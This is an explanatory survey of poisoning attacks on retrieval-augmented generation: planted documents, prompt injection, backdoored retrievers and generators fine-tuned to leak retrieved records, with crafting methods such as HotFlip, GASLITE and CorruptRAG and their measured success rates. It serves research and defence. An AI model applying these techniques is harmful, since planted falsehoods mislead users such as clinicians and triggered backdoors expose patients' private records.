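# Poisoning retrieval-augmented generation: manipulated documents, backdoors and the extraction of private data

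## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where it can be poisoned

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents when a question arrives, and a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, answers from them. A language model by itself answers from what it learned in training. That knowledge ends at a cutoff date and contains nothing from an organisation's private files, and the model may fill gaps in it with plausible inventions, called hallucinations. RAG adds a collection of documents, the knowledge base, which the operator can update at any time without retraining the model.

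*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method with a language model of 400 million parameters and a searchable copy of Wikipedia. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists medical question answering, legal drafting, educational chatbots and financial summaries among its later uses.

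A retrieval-augmented system answers from documents, so someone who can slip a document into its knowledge base may be able to change the answers, and someone who can slip examples into the training data may be able to change how the system's components behave. Security researchers call both attacks poisoning, which causes confusion, especially about leaks of private documents. Some leaks come from a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal switches on. In the best-known work on backdoors that extract documents, *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) poisoned only the data used to fine-tune the language model, that is, to train it further for a particular job. They left the knowledge base and the search component clean. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Phantom* that a planted document can also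 cause a leak, without any tampering with training, because it contains text that the model follows as an instruction while the system is running.

### One question in a hospital

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant for its staff, with a knowledge base of treatment guidelines, internal protocols and patients' discharge letters. The example is invented, but it resembles the healthcare provider in Peng and colleagues' scenario.

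Before the system takes any questions, software splits each document into chunks. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Chunk size is a compromise. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that large chunks can obscure a text's central point and small ones can break up its meaning. In attack studies, a "document" is often one of these chunks, so it may be only a single paragraph. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (typically hundreds). Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. The system stores the embeddings in an index.

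Now a nurse asks how long before an operation a patient should stop taking a blood thinner. The component that does the searching, the retriever, embeds the question as well and looks for the documents whose embeddings lie nearest to it:

R(Q) = arg top-k { sim(f(Q), g(d)) : d ∈ D }

Here Q is the question, D is the knowledge base and d is one document in it. The encoder f turns a question into an embedding, and the encoder g does the same for a document. Some retrievers use the same model for both. The function sim measures how close two embeddings are. It is usually the dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) or the cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both embeddings to length 1. R(Q) is the set of k documents retrieved, and "arg" indicates that the formula returns the documents rather than their scores.

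In a toy example with embeddings of only two numbers, the question is at (0.8, 0.6) and three documents are at (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot products with the question are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. With k = 2, the language model does not receive the third document, however accurate it may be, and a new document scoring 0.85 would replace the second. The formula does not measure whether a document is true, who wrote it or when.

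Many systems then use a slower model, called a reranker, to rescore a shortlist before the final k documents go to the language model. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that a reranker with ordinary, benign training weakens many existing poisoning attacks, and argues that tests on systems without one are incomplete.

The system then assembles a prompt from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the k documents and the nurse's question. The language model, or generator, writes an answer from this text and what it learned in training. All three parts reach the model as one run of text, so no physical barrier separates the guideline on blood thinners, a stranger's web page and the hospital's instructions, although they differ in authority.

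### Documents in the knowledge base

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write that if a system collects its texts from the internet, an attacker could plant documents by editing Wikipedia, posting fake news or hosting malicious websites. If the collection is private, an insider could plant them. They cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They assume that the attacker cannot read the rest of the knowledge base and has no access to the language model.

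How realistic this is depends on the collection. The hospital would be exposed if its assistant indexed public health websites or e-mail attachments, and much less exposed if a librarian approved every guideline by hand. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes an attacker who can add documents but not delete or alter existing ones, and leaves open whether even that would be possible in any particular deployment.

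The immediate victim is the person who asks the question. In the simplest attack, the document presents a falsehood as evidence. Zou and colleagues describe an attack of this kind that does not alter any training data. In their example, a system answers "Tim Cook" when someone asks who runs OpenAI. In the hospital, the falsehood might be a wrong interval before surgery.

A planted document can also contain instructions for the generator, which is a form of prompt injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The injection is direct when the user types the instructions and indirect when the system fetches them in a document or web page. Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection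 Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested injected instructions that made the generator insert a harmful link, advertise a service or ignore the user's question.

By planting instructions, an attacker can cause refusals and leaks as well as false answers. However, if the nurse's question retrieves a planted document containing an instruction to repeat everything in the generator's prompt, the leaked text appears on the nurse's screen, not the attacker's. The attacker gets the text only by asking the question personally or if the system has tools, such as e-mail access, that can send it outside.

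### Training data of the retriever

A retriever learns from pairs, each consisting of a question and a passage that answers it. Training adjusts the encoders so that the two halves of a pair move together and other passages move away. Clop and Teglia write the usual objective, the contrastive loss, for one question as

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the question and its own passage, and the sum runs over the similarities s⁻ between the question and passages that do not answer it. The loss shrinks as s⁺ grows relative to the rest. The arithmetic is the same whether the pair is honest or not, so an attacker who supplies pairs can teach the retriever that a certain kind of question belongs with a certain document.

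The result is a backdoor in the retriever. It is activated by a feature of the question called the trigger, which may be a rare word, an ordinary name, a topic or something less visible. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) used grammatical mistakes as the trigger. Their retriever behaves normally when the question is well written but fetches the attacker's passages when it contains such mistakes. The attacker does not need access to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but must both poison the training pairs and plant the passages that the trigger will bring up.

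Clop and Teglia's attack, which uses a topic as its trigger, has the same two requirements. The victim must fine-tune a retriever on the attacker's dataset and take in a collection containing one malicious document. Clop and Teglia acknowledge that this is more complex than planting documents alone.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that needs no planted document. The attacker publishes a retriever that already contains a backdoor, and the victim downloads it and runs it over an unchanged collection. NIST would call this model poisoning, because the attacker controls the model's parameters, and would reserve data poisoning for control over training examples. The distinction helps an operator decide what to inspect, since a hospital that vets every document and training example could still install a backdoored model. The study concerns agentic search, in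 which a language model writes follow-up queries and decides when to stop, so poor results in one round can misdirect the next. The attacker can hide useful evidence, make the retriever keep returning one chosen document that was already in the collection, or prolong the search and raise its cost.

The attack harms the operator who installed the retriever and the users whose questions contain the trigger. A retriever only selects text. Even when the documents are clean, it can cause a wrong answer or a failure to answer by withholding relevant passages or selecting misleading ones. To make the generator reproduce private files, the attacker would normally also need something else, such as a document with an injected instruction for the retriever to deliver.

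### Fine-tuning data of the generator

An attacker can also poison a third part of the system, the language model. Peng and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small share of poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data, but who doesn't control the training or know anything about the retriever or the knowledge base. These examples train the model to copy or reword the documents in its prompt whenever the question contains a trigger, and to answer as usual otherwise.

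The hospital could acquire such a model by adopting one that a third party has already fine-tuned for medical questions, or by doing the fine-tuning itself on a public medical dataset mixed with its own documents. In either case, the attacker needs no access to the private discharge letters during training. The model learns to copy text from stand-in documents and later does the same with whatever the hospital's retriever fetches.

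In this attack the attacker is a user, and the victims are the hospital and the patients in its files, whereas a planted falsehood harms the user. The attacker therefore needs to be able to ask the system questions after deployment, as anyone can with a public chatbot and staff can with an internal assistant. Each triggered question can expose at most the k documents in the prompt, so extracting a large collection would take many questions on varied subjects.

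Besides leaking data, a model with poisoned training can summarise incorrectly or produce degenerate output when a query contains a trigger word or phrase, according to NIST. A backdoored generator could in principle give the nurse a false answer or no answer.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

White-box access means full knowledge of the system under attack, including the model's parameters, and black-box access means minimal knowledge. NIST places grey-box access between the two. In practice, the labels depend on which component a study is describing. For Zou and colleagues, white-box means access to the retriever's parameters, and their black-box attacker cannot query the retriever. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, the white-box attacker knows the reranker but not the retriever or generator. Peng and colleagues call their attacker's access black-box, although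 that attacker can query the finished system freely. The black-box attacker in *ToxicRAG* knows the target questions in advance.

The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed, is not comparable across studies either, because they define success differently. Zou and colleagues count a target question as a success when the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. When Clop and Teglia test the retriever alone, they count a success when at least one of the k retrieved documents is poisoned, regardless of what the generator would do with it. Peng and colleagues count an attack as successful if it extracts at least one of the top three documents, and they treat output as verbatim when its overlap with the source in named entities (such as people and places) exceeds 95%.

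Leak studies also report ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two texts. Lin's *ROUGE* introduced it in 2004 for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. The score is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the original, precision is its length divided by the length of the copy, and ROUGE-L combines the two. For example, the copy "police kill the gunman" shares three of its four words, in order, with the original "police killed the gunman", so recall, precision and ROUGE-L are all 3/4 = 0.75.

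Many studies multiply the score by 100. Peng and colleagues use ROUGE-LSum, a variant for texts of several sentences. A value near the maximum means the output reproduces a record almost word for word, but a low value is only weak evidence that nothing private leaked, because a paraphrase can still reveal a diagnosis.

### The three entry points compared

Some published classifications divide the field differently. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) sorts attacks into knowledge poisoning, prompt injection and retriever backdoors, which leaves no place for a poisoned generator. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by the point where the attacker first acts. Of the 64 attack papers they classify, 42 are about poisoning knowledge before retrieval, including Clop and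 Teglia's paper on a retriever backdoor. They put the study by Peng and colleagues under the extraction of private knowledge through a compromised generator. There is therefore far more research on planted documents than on poisoned generators.

| Where the poison sits | What the attacker must control | Who suffers | What the attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the knowledge base | A way to add text to the collection | Users who ask the affected questions; for leaks, the owner of the documents | A false answer, a refusal, or a leak through injected instructions |
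| Training data of the retriever | Some training pairs, and usually a planted document as well | The operator, and users whose questions contain the trigger | Misleading or missing evidence, and so a false answer or none; a leak normally needs an injected instruction too |
| Fine-tuning data of the generator | Some fine-tuning examples, and for leaks the ability to question the finished system | For leaks, the owner of the documents and the people they describe | Retrieved documents, word for word or paraphrased; in principle also false answers and refusals |

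## Why a crafted document is retrieved

A poisoned document must meet two conditions to succeed. Under the retrieval condition, it must rank among the top k documents for the target question, which are the ones the generator reads. Under the generation condition, the generator must give the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues, who defined these conditions, test the second with the document alone in the prompt, reasoning that a document that works alone is more likely to work beside others. The test is a heuristic, because a real prompt may contain four genuine documents that contradict the planted one, and several planted documents that each fail alone might succeed together.

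A document can meet one condition and fail the other. Zou and colleagues tested documents built to meet only one, using Natural Questions, a benchmark with a knowledge base of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. They planted five documents per question in a system that retrieves the top five (k = 5). Documents containing only the target question took all five places, but the system gave the attacker's answer to just 3% of questions. Documents optimised only to force the answer almost never reached the top five, and succeeded for 2%. Plain false passages, with nothing added to help retrieval, succeeded for 69%, and for 100% on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from several passages. So a false text on the right subject can sometimes meet both conditions without special crafting.

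An attack whose documents rank higher can still change fewer answers. *ToxicRAG* compares attacks that plant one document per question, including its own, which presents the false answer as a recent correction of the old one. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions under Zou and colleagues' attack and for 47% under ToxicRAG's. Yet Zou and colleagues' attack changed 32% of a small Llama model's answers, while ToxicRAG's changed 88%. The test used only about 120 genuine passages, and its ranking figures count any planted document, including one written for a different question.

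### Building the two parts

A crafted document must rank high enough to be retrieved and must lead the model to the false answer. These conditions can conflict, since the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build the document P by joining two texts end to end, written P = S ⊕ I, where S is there to get the document retrieved and I to produce the false answer.

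The attacker first has a language model write I, a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker then asks a model the question with only that passage as context, and requests a new passage if the model doesn't give the false answer. This took between one and three attempts per document on average.

An attacker with no access to the retriever uses the question as S. In *TRIS*, a study of a defence, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) found that a paraphrase of the question ranks almost as high as an exact copy and gets past a filter that looks for shared words. Poisoned documents are also often retrieved when the user words the question differently than the attacker expected. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 reword medical questions after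 the poisoned documents had been finalised. The documents still reached the top two results about 80% of the time in most settings.

An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can search for a better S. Using f for the question encoder and g for the document encoder, as before, the aim is

S = arg max over S′ of sim( f(Q), g(S′ ⊕ I) )

Crafting the text is difficult because it consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts as the colours of an image can. Trying every substitution is also slow, since 100 positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens give three million possible single swaps.

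HotFlip, the method Zou and colleagues use, narrows the search. It computes the gradient of the similarity score, which shows how the score would respond to small changes in the numbers representing each token. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap, runs the encoder on only the most promising ones, keeps the best, and repeats. The resulting text is often nonsense to a human reader, but the text in I stays readable if the attacker changes only S.

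Full access to the retriever helped Zou and colleagues only slightly on Natural Questions. Poisoned documents filled 96% of the top-five places when S was a copy of the question and 100% when they optimised S. Optimising S took about 26 seconds per document, while copying the question took almost no time.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows why copying the question works. Suppose the question's embedding points along one axis. Treat the poisoned document's embedding as the sum of a part aligned with the question, with weight 2, and an unrelated payload at right angles to it, with weight 1. The cosine similarity between the document and the question is then

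2 / √(2² + 1²) = 2/√5 ≈ 0.89

If the best genuine documents score 0.82 and 0.79, the poisoned one ranks first. With k = 2, it also pushes the second genuine document out of the prompt.

The payload lowers the poisoned document's cosine similarity to the question. If r is the payload's weight divided by the weight of the aligned part, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²). The document loses first place once r passes about 0.70 and drops out of the top two past about 0.78. A payload about the same subject as the question would lower the cosine less, because some of its weight would add to the aligned part.

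Real embeddings do not add up this neatly, because the encoder reads the whole text together and each word can change what the others contribute. To test how far the picture holds, Xian and colleagues appended various texts to medical questions and recorded the direction in which the embedding moved. In Contriever, an open retriever common in attack studies, and MedCPT, a biomedical one, the average shift was nearly perpendicular to the question's embedding, at 92° to 99°. In Contriever, the shift changed the dot product with the question by at most 0.13 on average, compared with a dot product of 2.95 between the question and itself. They call this property orthogonal augmentation.

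This regularity has been measured, but not proved for every encoder. The argument drawn from it concerns the dot product, which doesn't change when the shift is at right angles to the question's embedding. Cosine similarity also depends on the length of the shift. A perpendicular shift as long as the question's embedding would reduce the cosine from 1 to 0.71.

Genuine documents make this easier for the attacker because they tend to lie far from the questions they match. For five sets of medical questions, Xian and colleagues measured the angle between each question and its five nearest textbook passages. The angles averaged around 70° for Contriever (a cosine of about 0.34) and 41° to 53° for MedCPT (about 0.60 to 0.75). The genuine documents in the example, with scores of 0.82 and 0.79, are therefore harder to outrank than these passages were on average. The passages probably lie so far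 away because a textbook answers questions without repeating them, whereas a poisoned document can begin with the question.

Across 225 combinations of collection, retriever, question set and payload, the poisoned documents made by Xian and colleagues reached the top two results in 58% to 100% of cases. The payload's subject made little difference, but the question set mattered more. They suspect that longer questions helped because the payload then changes the document's overall meaning less.

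### Why a large knowledge base offers little protection

A retriever selects documents by rank, so five poisoned documents can be retrieved even from a knowledge base of millions. Let s(k) be the score of the k-th best genuine document for a question. A single poisoned document enters the top k if it scores above s(k). Adding a million documents about other subjects, all scoring below s(k), does not change that threshold, so the poisoned document keeps its rank even though the poisoned share of the knowledge base falls.

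The threshold is higher for an attacker who wants several places in the top k. For m poisoned documents to be retrieved together, each must outscore the (k − m + 1)th-best genuine document. To take three places out of five, for example, all three must outscore the third-best genuine document.

Zou and colleagues' results fit this account. Five documents are about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions knowledge base, yet poisoned documents filled 96% of the top-five places. When the researchers put the same questions to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, almost eight times as large, the share was still 95%.

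Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measure the share of the k retrieved documents that are poisoned. They planted three passages per question, each supporting the same false claim in different words. At least one reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%, making up a majority of what the generator read. This set-up favoured the attacker because the passages skipped the first stage of the search, a keyword match that produces a shortlist of 50. When the passages had to pass that stage too, the figures fell to 76.6% and 19.9%. The keyword stage made the attack harder, but not because of the collection's size.

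Overlooking this distinction can undermine a formal guarantee. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, prove a lower bound on the accuracy of a system that uses their filter. The theorem assumes that, before filtering, the chance that a retrieved text is poisoned equals the poisoned share of the knowledge base. That would be reasonable if the retriever drew documents at random. With five poisoned documents in 2.7 million, this assumption implies about 0.00001 poisoned documents in a top five, whereas Zou and colleagues found 4.8.

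*ToxicRAG* tested the effect of collection size more directly. It kept the relevant documents for 100 HotpotQA questions and added random ones to reach sizes between 1,000 and 100,000 documents. In a single run, the success of its own attack varied less with size than that of an earlier attack. Some of the random documents may be relevant, so even this design cannot fully separate the effect of size from that of competition.

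Adding relevant documents does raise the threshold for retrieval. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) expanded Natural Questions with more texts containing the correct answers. They measured retrieval with an F1 score, which combines the poisoned share of the top k with the share of planted documents that were retrieved. For the version of Zou and colleagues' attack that copies the question, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.48, and the share of answers changed fell from 62% to 11%. A subject that a knowledge base covers in one passage is therefore a much easier target than one it covers in fifty, whatever the total size of the knowledge base.

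Carefully optimised passages can still be retrieved when many other documents compete with them. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, invented a phone brand and promoted it with ten passages in a collection of 8.8 million. About 115,000 passages in the collection mentioned the iPhone or related terms, and the researchers added 200 advertisements for real brands, some of them direct answers to likely questions. Ten plain advertisements for the invented brand never reached the top ten results. After optimisation, the brand appeared there for 76% of unseen questions about buying a phone, about as often as the iPhone.

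An operator can also change k, but a larger k has opposing effects. It lowers the score a document needs to be retrieved, but it also brings in more genuine documents alongside the poisoned ones. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, which used five poisoned documents and a reranker, attack success rose and then fell as k increased from 1 to 10. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that most attacks on the original Natural Questions collection stayed highly effective regardless of k.

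### One document for many questions

So far the attacker has aimed at one question at a time. Aiming at many requires a document close to all of them, and here the shape of the embedding space matters. For n questions and one document p, the average dot product is

(1/n) Σ f(qᵢ) · g(p) = [ (1/n) Σ f(qᵢ) ] · g(p)

The right-hand side depends on the questions only through their average embedding, the centroid. The attacker can therefore compute the centroid from a sample of questions and search for text whose embedding aligns with it, without reading the knowledge base. Ben-Tov and Sharif derive their GASLITE attack this way. The method is an approximation, because a high average similarity does not guarantee that the text ranks in the top k for each question.

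Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best set of several documents to plant is NP-hard, by relating it to the problem of covering a set with as few subsets as possible. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, but an attacker needs only an approximate solution. They group similar questions into clusters and write one document for each, using an improved version of HotFlip that changes several tokens per round.

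The attack works less well when the targeted questions are more varied. When it targeted one known question, the crafted document always ranked first on all nine retrievers tested. When ten documents targeted a theme, such as Harry Potter, at least one reached the top ten for more than half of unseen questions on six of the nine retrievers, averaged over eight themes. When 100 documents targeted questions of every kind, at least one reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of unseen questions on most retrievers. The attack used the retrievers' parameters, but *TROPT* (2026) reports that ten passages were also retrieved for most Harry Potter questions with an OpenAI embedding model available only through an API.

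Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested a hypothetical attack that puts the centroids themselves into the index, as if some text had exactly those embeddings, to see whether the search for words limited GASLITE. For questions on a theme, GASLITE achieved most of what the hypothetical attack did. Much of its remaining failure therefore comes from how spread out the questions are in the embedding space.

Documents close to unusually many questions, known as hubs, also occur naturally and are a known problem in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, made one deliberately by slightly altering an image so that its embedding moved towards the centroid of 100 random captions. In a collection of 5,000 images, the altered image came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 caption searches, compared with 102 for the most frequent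 natural hub. The experiment shows what is possible in an embedding space, but it used images, whose pixels an attacker can adjust almost continuously. GASLITE's much weaker results on varied questions suggest that text retrievers are harder to dominate in this way, though the embedding models also differed.

### Why some embedding models are easier to attack

Ben-Tov and Sharif found large differences between retrievers, which they link partly to the similarity measure. Under the dot product, unlike cosine similarity, a document with a very long embedding can score highly even when that embedding points only roughly towards the question's. The optimised passages did have unusually long embeddings on retrievers that use the dot product. Contriever was the extreme case, with one passage reaching the top ten for every unseen question on a theme.

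Zhang, Xin and colleagues also found the dot product more vulnerable. Zou and colleagues saw little difference between the dot product and cosine when they copied the question into the document, a method that does not depend on exploiting length. When they optimised S instead, the retrieval score on MS-MARCO, a benchmark built from web searches, fell from 0.94 with the dot product to 0.76 with cosine.

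A second factor is anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow part of the space. If embeddings of 768 numbers were spread evenly, two unrelated texts would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the toxic statements they wanted to promote with unrelated search questions and found an average cosine of 0.02 in the MiniLM model and 0.69 in E5, which was easier to attack. Anisotropy would help an attacker by bringing the questions closer together, so that one document can be near more of them. High scores alone do not help, since genuine documents score higher too.

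Both explanations rest on correlations across a few models. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the causes to future work, including why long embeddings are harder to produce in some dot-product retrievers than in others.

### What the geometry leaves out

An attacker can use these arguments to work out which score to raise, but not to predict how often an attack will succeed on a particular system. In *Divide and Doubt* (2026), which tested the same poisoned passages on three widely used retrievers, 85.9% reached the top five with Contriever, 81.1% with ANCE and 42.6% with DPR. Newer retrievers built from large language models also vary widely in their resistance, according to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026).

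The calculations above treat P as one unit, but deployed systems may split documents into chunks before indexing them, which can separate S from I or mix either with ordinary text. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this in OpenWebUI, a popular chat application, using its default chunking settings. They scattered ten of their Harry Potter passages through the text of the first novel and loaded all seven books. At least one planted passage still reached the top three for 65% of the 20 test questions.

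There is no comparable mathematical account of the generation condition. The geometry of embeddings does not determine whether a language model will follow a planted passage, a genuine one beside it, or what it learned in training. In the OpenWebUI test, the planted passages were meant to make answers about Harry Potter negative, but only 35% of the answers were.

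## Experiments with poisoned documents

Measuring how often a generator repeats claims from planted documents requires an experiment. In most studies, researchers take a public benchmark with a knowledge base, pick some of its questions, and make up a wrong answer to each. They then add supporting documents to the knowledge base and count how often the system gives those wrong answers.

### Early attacks on the retriever alone

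Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, attacked only the search. They used the retriever's parameters to find strings of tokens, meaningless to a human reader, that it would return for all kinds of questions. Such passages could spoil a search engine's results, but they contain no answer for a language model to repeat. When Zou and colleagues ran the method against complete RAG systems, its passages took 97% to 100% of the top-five places on three benchmarks, but the systems gave the attacker's answer to only 1% to 3% of the questions.

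### Five documents per question

Later work usually uses PoisonedRAG as its baseline. Zou and colleagues designed this attack to meet both the retrieval and the generation condition. They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each of Natural Questions (with a knowledge base of 2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). GPT-4 made up a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers checked by hand that it differed from the right one. They planted five documents per question, the same number that the system retrieves for each question. Before the attack, the system correctly answered 70% of the questions from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO.

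The attack succeeded for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions when the generator was Google's PaLM 2 and the attacker had no access to the retriever. Across eight generators, from GPT-4 down to small Llama 2 and Vicuna models, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Switching between three retrievers changed little. Access to the retriever's parameters raised the success rate with some generators and lowered it with others, in one case from 91% to 74%. Zou and colleagues suspect that optimising the text slightly damages its meaning, and that copying the question into the text also makes the generator more likely to give the attacker's answer.

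The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output, which overstates the success rate a little. GPT-4 once wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber did in reality. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

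In this set-up the planted documents usually fill all five places, so the generator sees no genuine evidence. The researchers therefore also varied how many of the five were poisoned. On Natural Questions, one poisoned document changed 48% of the answers, two changed 76%, three 84%, four 90% and five 100%. A generator that sided with the majority would have resisted one or two poisoned documents. But Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that for most Natural Questions queries, only one of the five documents in a clean system supports the correct answer, so when one of the five is poisoned, often only one of the other four supports it.

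Raising k has a similar diluting effect. Zou and colleagues found that with five planted documents, the attack's success rate stayed high up to k = 5 and then fell, because every further document was genuine. It fell slowly, and at k = 50, when about a tenth of the retrieved documents were poisoned, the attack still changed 41% of the answers on HotpotQA. Planting more documents raised the success rate until their number reached k, after which the rate levelled off.

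The attack also worked on more elaborate systems. It succeeded 73% to 87% of the time against Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess retrieved texts before relying on them. Checking for relevance does little against poisoned documents because they are designed to be relevant. Agentic search was harder to mislead, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three benchmarks.

Users asking questions the attack did not target would hardly have noticed it. Zou and colleagues put 1,000 such questions to the poisoned Natural Questions system. The retriever returned a planted document for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An operator who monitors only average answer quality would probably miss an attack this narrow.

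Some attacks failed because genuine documents still reached the generator. Others failed because the planted passage itself revealed the correct answer. For example, one passage said that the ion "typically known as" acetate was now called sulfate, and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate".

### One document per question

Five poisoned documents on one narrow question might attract attention, and they almost automatically outnumber the genuine evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked 50 Natural Questions queries and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five retrieved texts contained the correct answer. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one document per question.

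A CorruptRAG document starts with the question, then gives the correct answer, labels it as out of date and presents the false answer as current. The attacker must therefore know the correct answer, which PoisonedRAG does not require. One version of CorruptRAG fills in a fixed template, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the template as ordinary prose, which is meant to affect related questions as well.

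The researchers tested 100 questions from each of the same three benchmarks on four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. CorruptRAG succeeded for 84% to 98% of the questions. PoisonedRAG, when limited to one document and without access to the retriever, succeeded for 52% to 83%. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, both attacks got their document into the top five at least 98% of the time, so the difference arose in the generator. A likely explanation is that CorruptRAG's document includes a warning about outdated sources, which makes a genuine passage with the correct answer look outdated to the generator.

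GPT-4o was the hardest of the four models to mislead in five of six comparisons, but CorruptRAG still changed at least 84% of its answers. Raising the number of retrieved texts (k) from 5 to 30 made little difference. For the template version on Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 78% when the question came after the claim instead of before it.

*ToxicRAG* describes an attack that presents a false answer as an update to the accepted one. A language model first gives the accepted answer, then invents events that supposedly overturned it and a list of institutions that endorse the new one. It combines these into a paragraph of up to 220 words. If a test model given the paragraph does not repeat the false answer, the attacker's model revises the paragraph, up to twice. In the paper's example, Greg Wise played Mr Willoughby in the film *Sense and Sensibility*, but the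 planted text claims that newly catalogued studio contracts show it was Hugh Grant.

The study used four generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters. ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of the questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO. In all twelve combinations of benchmark and generator, it matched the best of four earlier attacks, each also limited to one document, or beat it by up to 11 percentage points.

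That lead is weak evidence that ToxicRAG is the stronger attack. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. Two results reported for ToxicRAG on Natural Questions, 88% and 71%, used the same generator, retriever and k, yet they differ by more than the attack's biggest lead over a rival.

The collections were also far smaller than the benchmarks' full knowledge bases. For Natural Questions, the 100 planted documents made up nearly half the collection. For MS-MARCO, the collection included 9,139 genuine passages, and a planted document reached the top five for only 66% of the questions. The generators' answers reflected the false claim for 61% to 63% of the questions, nearly as many, so retrieval was the main limit on the attack.

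Estimates of a single attack's success rate also vary widely between studies. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG with one poisoned document succeeded for 52% to 69% of questions in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests and for 30% to 46% in the ToxicRAG paper's. The two studies used different generators, document collections and ways of judging success. Rates from different studies are therefore a poor basis for comparing attacks.

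### More documents with the correct answer

Zhang, Xin and colleagues built a benchmark to compare 13 attacks under the same conditions. The default system used Contriever and cosine similarity to retrieve five texts (k = 5), and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate the answers and judge them. The researchers left out any question for which the clean system already gave the attacker's answer.

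Most attacks worked well in the standard version. CorruptRAG changed 89% of the answers on Natural Questions with its template and 88% in its rewritten form. Planted instructions to give the false answer changed 94%. PoisonedRAG changed only 62%, although the researchers used Zou and colleagues' own code. This was partly because GPT-4o mini, which wrote the false passages in the main test, often failed to produce a persuasive one within the allowed number of attempts. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages for the same system, PoisonedRAG changed 84%.

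The expanded versions of the benchmark add 5 or 30 texts with the correct answer for each question. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell to 11% with 5 added texts and to 3% with 30. Three attacks designed to make the system refuse to answer succeeded on 59% to 87% of questions without the added texts, but on only 1% to 5% with 5 of them.

The rewritten version of CorruptRAG held up best. Across five benchmarks, it still changed 47% to 66% of the answers with 5 added texts and 12% to 44% with 30. Its advantage came mainly from its effect on the generator. With 5 added texts on Natural Questions, its retrieval score was slightly lower than PoisonedRAG's (an F1 of 0.40 compared with 0.48), but it changed 50% of the answers, while PoisonedRAG changed 11%.

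Zhang, Xin and colleagues write in their introduction that the template version of CorruptRAG remained effective, but in their results its success rate fell from 89% to 14% with 5 added texts and to 0% with 30. The cause was retrieval, where F1 dropped from 0.86 to 0.07 and then to zero. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had found CorruptRAG much more robust in their own test of adding correct knowledge, where the template version fell only from 97% to 80% and the rewritten version from 95% to 81%. The attack's robustness evidently depends on details such as how many correct texts it competes with and how high they rank.

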